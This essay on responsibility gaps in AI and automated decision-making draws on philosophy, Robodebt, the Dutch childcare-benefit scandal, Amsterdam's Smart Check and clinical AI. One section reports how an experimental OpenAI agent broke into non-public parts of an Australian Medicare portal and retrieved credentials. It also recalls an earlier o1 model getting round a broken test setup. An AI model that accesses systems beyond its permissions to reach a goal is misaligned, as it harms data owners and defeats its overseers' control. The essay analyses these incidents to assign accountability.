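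Limits do not prevent harm when a harmful output looks just like a good one. A developer cannot write a rule that blocks wrong diagnoses, because a developer with such a rule would not need the system. When designers fix the goal, Matthias's argument therefore covers only harms that reasonable testing would have missed and no sensible limit would have prevented. They make up a much narrower class than everything learning machines do, and they resemble the loss of the first Mars vehicle.

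### Gaps that people choose

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap could arise only from human decisions, not from technological complexity alone. People would have to build, release and accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and also accept that nobody answers for them. Neither is inevitable. Funders, regulators, buyers and the public all affect what engineers build. Johnson cites a 2012 US defence department publication that favoured robots supporting human decisions over more independent ones. Even if people accept machines they cannot control, they can still require the manufacturers to account for them.

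Johnson says she is concerned with accountability, in the sense of answerability. A society can decide to make developers answerable, but it cannot make anyone blameworthy by decision, since every scapegoat would then deserve his treatment. Her argument therefore establishes that developers can be made answerable but leaves open whether they deserve blame. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI by declaring that they do. Such a declaration by a chief executive may well mean that she owes the victims an explanation, but it cannot make her guilty of something she could not have foreseen.

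Matthias has since put more weight on human power. *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (Irish Times, 2023) reports his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Johnson describes two replies from other critics, who reject the control condition altogether. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini point out that people are sometimes responsible for outcomes they could not control, as under strict liability. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers are professionally responsible for dangerous products, whether or not they can control them.

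The appeal to strict liability refutes Matthias's claim that manufacturers cannot justly be liable. It can be fair to make a lift company pay for an injury, since the company profits from its lifts and can spread the cost across its customers. But strict liability is fair partly because it involves no accusation of wrongdoing, so its fairness does not show that blame without control is fair. The appeal to professional duty is compatible with the view that blame requires control. An engineer controls whether she runs the tests, describes the limits honestly and approves the product. If she skips the tests, she deserves blame for that, even if she had no control over what the machine did a year later.

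### Tracing blame to the decision to release

Philosophers call this tracing. When someone lacked control at the moment of the harm, philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice that led to it, such as the decision to drive made by the driver who knew he had epilepsy. For a developer, the earlier choice is usually the decision to release the system.

Matthias comes close to accepting this. In a note, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts if the manual does not describe their dangers properly. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But a manufacturer that knows enough to write the warning knows enough to be responsible for deciding to sell. The lack of a safer system might justify that decision, but it would not show that nobody made it.

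Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule for tracing responsibility when nobody controlled an outcome. Responsibility should fall mainly on people who intentionally and voluntarily took the actions that made the situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit personally. Gong claims that every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

An expected benefit is a good reason to make someone pay for a harm, but a poor guide to whether they are to blame. A charity that gives untested lung-cancer software to village clinics and expects nothing in return is more reckless than a company that tests its product for two years and sells it at a profit. Yet the company meets both of Gong's conditions, even if its product causes a harm that no test would have revealed. Tracing keeps the knowledge condition but applies it earlier, to what the developer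 could foresee when it released the system.

Sometimes a developer is clearly responsible because it knew that it could not foresee enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, hold that if a manager at a car company puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, the manager is to blame for what happens. They are less sure about blaming the engineers who developed the technology, because engineers have less power over management's decisions.

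### Four gaps and a comparison with bridges

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four connected problems, and that Matthias addressed only the gap in culpability, their word for blameworthiness.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
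| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she reached with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders can hardly examine |
| Active responsibility | People who regard preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | A manager sincerely believes that her products help the public and that their side effects are not her concern |

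An excuse that works for one responsibility gap may not work for another. Unpredictable behaviour can excuse a developer from blame, but it does not excuse a company that keeps its software secret from competitors and so leaves a doctor unable to explain her diagnosis. A lack of active responsibility can also make the culpability gap look larger than it is, because developers who think side effects are somebody else's concern will not look for them and can later say truthfully that they did not know about them.

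These gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced them long before AI did, and *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI gap is really a problem of many hands or of collective agency. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that much of the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility.

If responsibility gaps are old, they may also be tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if using it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and makes the failure rate as low as is technically feasible. In Da Silva's terms,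 they are saying that the intuition that somebody must be to blame is too demanding.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some harms without blame are acceptable. But they reply that the comparison with bridges assumes a standard of reasonable care, and whether anyone can set such a standard for AI is what is in dispute. If engineers alone decide what is feasible, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, even though a well-informed public would disagree. Courts faced a similar problem in medicine. They used to rely on professional opinion to decide whether a doctor had been negligent, but have moved away from relying on it alone, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests.

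This is the best argument that a responsibility gap remains, but it also shows that the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Both can accept that a developer who took reasonable care deserves no blame, but neither has an account of what reasonable care is.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest designing systems so that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do, recognises a moral responsibility for its behaviour, and can meet that responsibility. The clinic's software may have failed this requirement. The engineers understood the estimates but may not have known that clinics would apply them to a woman with a lump. The managers knew which appointments were urgent but may not have understood the estimates. A company can check before release whether such a person exists, but the requirement does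 not specify how much that person should have found out.

### A test for foreseeability

Someone judging a developer can ask three questions about the time before release.

1. **What did the developer know?** This includes its own test results, complaints, near misses and whatever any competent person in the field knows.
2. **What would ordinary testing have shown?** Ordinary testing is what a competent developer would do, given the cost of the tests and how serious the harm could be. It may be more than competitors usually do.
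3. **What had others already reported?** Researchers, customers or rivals may have described the same problem in a similar system.

If answering any of these questions would have revealed the harm, the harm was foreseeable, and the developer needs a good reason for having gone ahead. Otherwise, ignorance excuses the developer from blame, though it may still owe an explanation or compensation.

As with the misuse of facial recognition, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. A useful description is just specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Double-booking will sometimes turn away a patient with an urgent symptom" is specific enough, because it suggests exempting urgent appointments. It also helps to use documents written before the harm, since warnings look clearer to people who know what happened next.

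The algorithm that predicted hospital patients' costs shows why customary testing is too low a standard. A developer that tested only what its competitors tested would have found nothing wrong. But a competent developer selling a tool to find sick patients should have compared its scores with how sick the patients were, and the manufacturer could probably have done so. Researchers made that comparison and published the problem in 2019, so a developer that uses cost to represent need can no longer say it did not know.

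### A legitimate goal and harmful means

The test is harder to apply to an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Its developers may set an unobjectionable goal and still be surprised by how the agent pursues it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account. OpenAI ran the experimental model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. To train and evaluate the model, the company gave it research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures, then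 got into non-public parts of the portal and searched internal files for the answer.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles condemned the breach but called its impact "relatively minor", because the data were aggregated statistics and did not include any individual's medical data. He said a government task force would investigate whether the breach was illegal.

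OpenAI, which both developed and deployed the model, set the goal and the model found the means, so the model was goal-specified rather than self-directed. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". They were accidental in that nobody at the company intended them, but people can foresee accidents, and the simpler the means, the less surprising it is that a capable model found them.

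OpenAI knew that the model had fewer safeguards than its public products and could reach live websites. It also knew that models sometimes pursue goals in unplanned ways. In September 2024, it had published an account of a hacking exercise in which the target machine failed to start, but its o1 model still got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system. OpenAI knew the scale of its work too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a model does something once in a billion runs on average, the chance of it happening at least once in two billion runs is about 86 per cent. At that scale, a developer should expect rare behaviour, though it cannot predict which run will produce it.

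The breach happened during training and evaluation, which complicates the question about ordinary testing. OpenAI could first have run the model in a closed environment with copies of websites, where a break-in would have harmed nobody. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body before it turned to the Medicare portal. Monitoring could have caught this late warning and stopped the agent, although it would have had to be automatic if the attempts were only minutes apart.

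OpenAI has since added network restrictions, more monitoring and controls to block live internet access. Adding these precautions later does not prove that the company was negligent before, but it suggests that they were possible earlier. If copies of websites are a poor substitute for the internet and a research agent has to go online eventually, as the company's defenders could argue, that is a reason to put it online in stages, with the strictest safeguards at the start. In June, OpenAI instead let an experimental model reach live websites with fewer safeguards than its finished products have.

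The part of the test that most favours OpenAI is what others had reported. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls it "a new kind of cyber incident". The company's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, but that was in July, a month after the Medicare breach. However, the harm was new mainly because of who suffered it. It was foreseeable before June that an agent unable to find information might get round the restrictions protecting that information, and this risk was specific enough to suggest keeping an experimental agent away from live websites.

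OpenAI therefore deserves some blame for running the model as it did, though much less than someone who sends a hacker to break in. It deserves more for what it did after it found out, because the model's unpredictability cannot excuse the company's delay. Matthias warned that the maker of an agent might learn of a fault only much later, which may excuse some of the weeks before August. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public, and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement later that month said the model had retrieved credentials, so the company apparently did not know everything its agent had done when it first reported the breach.

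Kwon said that OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025 for other breaches. Whatever the review finds, a developer that now gives an experimental agent the same freedom on the live internet cannot claim that the risk was unreported.

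## What the deploying organisation decided: automated monitoring of benefit claimants

Between 2015 and 2019, Services Australia, the agency OpenAI emailed about the Medicare breach, ran a harmful automated debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The agency was then called the Department of Human Services. The software applied a rule written by officials, not one learned from data, and anyone who understood the rule could have predicted the results. Officials also chose whom to apply it to and decided what would happen to people who did not reply. Deployers make such choices even when they buy their software from somebody else.

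### A year's pay in 26 equal parts

Australia pays income support every fortnight and reduces it when the recipient earns money. The Social Security Act requires officials to consider what the person actually earned in each fortnight, but the Robodebt scheme used an average instead. A royal commission later investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's account of how the process worked.

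The department compared the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office with what each person had declared. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the period the employer had named, which was often the whole year. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the department concluded that it had overpaid them.

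Suppose a woman earns 1,300 Australian dollars in each of 13 fortnights at a packing shed and has no work in the other 13. She claims benefit only when she is out of work, and truthfully declares no earnings for those fortnights. Her employer reports $16,900 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it records income of $650 in every fortnight in which she earned nothing.

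To keep the sums simple, suppose a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. An income of $650 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by $250. Over 13 fortnights the department would calculate an overpayment of $3,250, and with the 10 per cent penalty it added to such debts, it would demand $3,575 from her even though she owes nothing.

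The average is $650 too high in half the fortnights and $650 too low in the other half, so it is right for the year as a whole, but she was on benefit only in the fortnights when it was too high. Averaging is exact for people who earn the same amount every fortnight and least accurate for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need income support. *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the royal commission, adds that averaging works badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

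### Four choices

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. It changed what it did with the differences.

| Choice | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Officers sought evidence of actual pay and used averages in limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | The software averaged the employer's total whenever the recipient supplied nothing better |
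| Population | About 20,000 files a year | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with later years added afterwards |
| Threshold | The largest differences and the likeliest overpayments | Differences that officers would mostly have left alone |
| What followed | An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer | The recipient had to disprove the debt or repay it |

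The initial plan was for about 289,000 cases a year, more than fourteen times the earlier number. The department had the staff to investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, so it could reach its target only if it stopped investigating most cases. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and those savings depended on skipping the investigations.

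Officials also made the debts hard to disprove. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. A recipient might need payslips from five years earlier, but the department had advised people on its website to keep them for six months, and some employers had gone out of business.

### Discretion moves to the people who write the system

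*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes this kind of change and distinguishes three ways of running an agency that decides large numbers of cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and has discretion in judging the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts into a computer, which guides or restricts the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases, and the remaining staff design the system, manage its operation or deal with questions and complaints from the public. The paper's examples are Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

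At the last stage, discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who turn the law into instructions a computer can follow, since laws rarely define every term precisely enough for a program. This can make decisions fairer, because a caseworker who dislikes a claimant can no longer act on that dislike. But the designers' choices can affect people as much as new legislation would, even though no legislature has voted on them.

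Before Robodebt, an officer who opened the packing-shed worker's file could have noticed that her work was seasonal and called her employer. An officer who failed to do so would have wronged one person, but the officials who decided to spread annual income evenly across 26 fortnights made the same mistake for everyone with irregular earnings. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the royal commission's finding that the removal of human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did".

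Robodebt never became a pure system-level bureaucracy. The online platform worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. These operators could help people upload payslips, but they had little power to object to the rule.

It is easier to find out who was responsible when an organisation makes decisions for a whole system instead of case by case. The decision to average incomes left a record in proposals, legal advice and emails, whereas if caseworkers had assessed each claimant, an investigator would have had to reconstruct thousands of separate judgments.

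### Who knew, and when

Two departments ran Robodebt. Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. Their lawyers, outside critics and a tribunal repeatedly warned them.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the law would have to change |
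| March 2015 | The earlier advice still applied | Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and wrote that no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Welfare groups and the press reported false debts and a suicide | Ministers defended the scheme; the department paused the online system for improvements, then resumed it |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts because averages did not prove them | The department corrected those cases and kept the rule |
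| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that the law did not permit averaging | The departments left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone in November |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal in 2015. He had presented averaging as a last resort after manual checks, though he knew his department could not carry out enough of them. The commission also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. In a report that April, the Ombudsman accepted that the system followed the law, and ministers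 then cited the report against critics.

An official who read that report without knowing its background had some excuse for trusting the scheme, but Wilson had none, because she had helped to mislead the person who wrote the report.

Judgments of what other officials knew have changed with the evidence. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the judge who approved a first settlement with victims said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, which victims used to claim that five senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v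 Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), a second judge considered that claim stronger for the period from 2017 onwards. The case settled, so the claim was not tested at trial.

On the strict view of the knowledge condition, people deserve blame only for what they believed was wrong or for culpable ignorance, so these documents are decisive. An outsider who applied this view in 2021 might have excused nearly everyone, partly because the government still held the evidence. On the "should have known" view, the main facts were already enough for blame. Officials were about to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, and lawyers in the neighbouring department had told them the method might be unlawful.

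### Sanctions and compensation

According to the royal commission, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. The Federal Court of Australia puts the unlawful claims at no less than $1.763 billion, an average of roughly $4,000 against each of about 433,000 people, some of whom killed themselves.

The first settlement added $112 million. The second, which the court approved in June 2026, provides up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million for the victims. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which is $1,000 or $1,750 depending on whether the government took money they did not owe, or ask for an individual assessment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027,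 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily reports that the scheme, which was meant to save $1.7 billion, has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

Individual officials have faced much lighter consequences. Information Age's *Failure of government* reports that an inquiry found 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions, but two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, could not receive any because they had left their posts, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner Releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry Report*. The anti-corruption commission cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison. It did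 not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit key statements they had made to its investigators. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such commissions can compel people to give evidence because prosecutors may not use it against them.

### Nationality as a sign of risk

Robodebt's inputs were ordinary payroll figures, but the Dutch tax authority's benefits office chose to use whether an applicant was a Dutch national, which it should never have done. From 2013 the office scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that learned from past cases, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The model used nationality until 2018. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and a year later it fined the tax authority €2.75 million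 for this and other misuse of nationality data.

Suppose one in ten applications contains a mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality. If the office examines 1,000 applications from foreign parents and only 100 from an equally large group of Dutch parents, it will find 100 mistakes among the foreign parents and ten among the Dutch parents. Every finding is correct, but the foreign parents, who were no more careless, face ten times as many demands for repayment.

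It would be unfair to suspect a particular parent because of other people's mistakes, even if foreign applicants did make more of them, perhaps because they had to fill in a form in their second language. A higher error rate would be a reason to improve the form or offer help.

Unlike in Robodebt, officials checked the cases the Dutch system selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Under the repayment policy, a parent who had failed to document a small part of her own contribution could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. Removing nationality from the model would not have changed that policy. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

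### Amsterdam tests a system and drops it

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to detect fraud without treating applicants unfairly. Its Smart Check software selected applications for social assistance that might need further investigation. The city described the system in a public register of government algorithms. The software used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city trained it on historical data and analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

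MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, after the city had given them several versions of the model and data on how it assessed real applicants. Early tests had found bias, so the city revised the model and piloted it on live applications, where it was neither fair nor effective. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, the remaining biases included one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

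A model can pass a test on old records and fail on new applicants for several reasons. If the old records cover only people whom staff chose to investigate, they may not resemble everyone who applies. Correcting one bias can also create another. If engineers adjust a model so that it wrongly flags fewer people born abroad, but it must still select the same number of applications, it will select other people instead, and some of the new errors may fall on a group that nobody was checking.

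The decision was easier because the system was neither fair nor effective, so it gave applicants and taxpayers no benefit to offset its errors. If the software had been unfair but very good at finding fraud, the city would have had to weigh the unfairness against the fraud it caught.

The city could stop because it had treated the pilot as a test that might end the project, and had not yet based its budget on the software's success. Human Services, by contrast, had promised large savings before it tested anything. Even a careful pilot can harm people, since an applicant whom the model wrongly flags may be investigated just when she needs money. A pilot is easier to justify if it is small, staff check every flag and the department repairs any resulting harm.

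Dropping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. The city still has to decide whom to investigate, and caseworkers have biases too. It would be inconsistent to reject software for unequal error rates without measuring those of the staff who replace it.

### What a deployer has to do

The first duty is to establish that the rule is lawful before applying it to anyone. The anti-corruption commission concluded that if somebody had sought competent independent legal advice on Robodebt, the government would very probably have approved it only after changing the law, if at all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, and that officials attach any legal advice on that question. These requirements would have made it much harder to leave averaging out of the Cabinet proposal.

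Deployers also have to test a system before they expand it, and act on the results. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted the department, so officials could expect the software to average the incomes of most of the others. They went ahead without a proper evaluation. In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release covering around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

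The department could have run a better test without sending any new letters. In its earlier manual reviews, it had obtained detailed pay records from employers. It could have taken a few hundred of those files, applied the averaging rule to the yearly totals and compared the resulting debts with those officers had established from the records. The packing-shed worker's problem would almost certainly have appeared within days.

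People also need an appeal they can use. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, so recipients could hardly identify errors in it. The royal commission recommended a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of any automated decision, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that Services Australia generally suspend recovery while a person disputes a debt.

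Even a good appeal process is not enough if the deployer corrects only the cases of people who use it. Suppose a faulty rule gives 1,000 people false debts, 20 appeal and all 20 win. The other 980 still have false debts. When tribunal members held that averages could not prove a debt, Human Services recalculated those appellants' debts and continued to use averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department to ignore them. When an appeal against a rule succeeds, the decision should go to someone with the power to change the rule.

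Finally, a deployer has to stop a system after a serious warning, though not after every complaint, since any large scheme produces some. How soon it should stop depends on how credible the warning is, how much harm would follow if it were true and how much would be lost by pausing. All three favoured stopping Robodebt by January 2017. The warnings came from the government's own lawyers as well as welfare groups, the alleged harms included a death, and the debts were already years old, so the government would have lost little by collecting them six months later. The royal commission held that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

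These duties still depend largely on the deployer's willingness to carry them out. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government promised to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney says he thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes. He had criticised averaging in an article published while the scheme was running, which helped persuade the government to ask for the legal advice it then left in draft.

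### Three defences

Many agencies buy their software, and deployers often say that the vendor built the system. Human Services could not say this, because its own officials designed the rule. A vendor is responsible for defects and for limits it conceals, but the deployer usually decides whether to send 20,000 letters a week, demand proof from five years ago or add a penalty. If a vendor refuses to explain how its system scores people, the deployer may truthfully say that it did not understand the scores. It is still responsible for choosing to make decisions about people's livelihoods with a product it could not understand.

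Public servants can say with some truth that ministers ordered the scheme. Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the royal commission described how pressure to find savings spread down through both departments. But when Morrison approved further work on the proposal in February 2015, he agreed that officials should pursue the necessary changes to the law, and did not order them to proceed without any. And an order to save money does not authorise officials to mislead another department about how they will do it.

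Ministers cannot simply blame the officials either. Morrison knew in February that the plan included averaging and that Social Services thought this required new legislation. In March he took a proposal to Cabinet which stated that no legislation was necessary, and he did not ask what had changed. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission later found that he had not acted corruptly. These findings are compatible, because he could have failed to ask an obvious question without being dishonest.

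A low error rate would be a weak defence, because even 5 per cent of the 866,857 planned cases would have been more than 43,000 people. Human Services could not even have given a reliable error rate, because it had not compared its averages with actual pay. Many recipients had been overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia noted in 2021 that about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information, not from averages, but these people had to supply that evidence themselves. Where the department relied on averages, it could not tell who owed money, because it had stopped collecting evidence of fortnightly earnings before it demanded repayment.

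## What the person using the system could do: clinical AI

The temporary staff who answered questions about Robodebt could do little about the rule behind the debts. A doctor usually has more freedom, because most clinical AI systems give advice that she can reject. That freedom makes it tempting to blame her both when she follows bad advice and when she rejects good advice.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. The system has a better record than he does, and he has been wrong before when he disagreed with it, so he does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay. Without the system, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgment.

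Lang and colleagues doubt that he failed in any duty. He knew the system was more accurate than he was and had no way to find out why it disagreed with him.

But whether he should have recommended a biopsy depends on how dangerous the procedure is compared with a delay, as well as on how accurate the system is. Suppose he and the system disagree in this way about 100 tumours, and the system is right about 90 of them. If he always defers, ten patients go home with untreated cancer. If he always recommends a biopsy, those ten get treatment in time and 90 others have a procedure they did not need. He could believe that the system is probably right about each patient and still recommend a biopsy every time. If he made a mistake, it was to treat "probably benign" as a reason not to check.

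Lang and colleagues are sceptical of a rule that sends every such disagreement to a second doctor, who may have the same weaknesses as the first. A biopsy avoids this problem because it supplies new evidence rather than another opinion about the same image.

Similar reasoning applies to a doctor who overrides a system that turns out to be right. She has a good excuse if she had examined the patient and found something the system had no data on, but not if her only reason was that she dislikes computers. Even a system that is better on average can make mistakes that people would catch. Lang and colleagues mention a Google system that made fewer errors reading mammograms than American radiologists did, yet missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a test had found.

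### Trusting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The radiologist who deferred may not have been biased, since he had good evidence that the system was more accurate. One test is whether he would have deferred to a colleague with the same record.

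*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports research showing that AI can prompt doctors to change their minds about treatment. A doctor who gets good advice ought to change her mind, so this alone is not automation bias. The doctors who did so little to correct the algorithm that predicted patients' costs are a more worrying example, because they had their own knowledge of the patients.

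Telling people to stay alert does not solve the problem. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on decades of research showing that pilots and other operators of automated machines generally become less aware as automation increases, lose skills they no longer practise, and are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after a mechanical failure, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had flown mainly highly automated Airbuses, and lack of practice may explain why the crew did not carry out the standard recovery from a stall.

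A radiologist who has read every scan with AI for ten years may likewise be unable to catch its mistakes. She could have kept up her skills to some extent, but the hospital that organised her work around the system is also responsible for their decline.

### Ignoring too much: the sepsis alarm

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. Staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to them, and eventually ignore one that is real.

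Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Hospitals therefore want early warnings. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

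Wong, Otles and colleagues tested this first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

| Group | Hospital stays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of all stays |
| Patients the model flagged | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
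| Patients with sepsis whom it flagged | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases (the sensitivity) |
| Patients with sepsis whom it missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 6,128 | 88% of flagged patients |

A nurse could learn little from an alert. About 7 per cent of all patients had sepsis, compared with about 12 per cent of those the model flagged and about 5 per cent of those it did not. A hospital could truthfully have said that 95 per cent of unflagged patients were free of sepsis, but so were 93 per cent of all patients.

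Many of the correct alerts were no help either, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. A nurse who finishes treating a bleeding patient before she answers such an alert is not obviously negligent. Her managers should expect some staff to ignore alerts that are wrong seven times out of eight.

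Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis based on billing codes. The model also counted antibiotics among the signs of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion.

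Those figures no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. They measured how often each version gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 50 per cent. The result was 82 to 92 per cent for the new version and 65 to 84 per cent for the old one, which had scored 63 per cent in the 2021 study.

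The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set its threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may miss many patients or overwhelm its staff.

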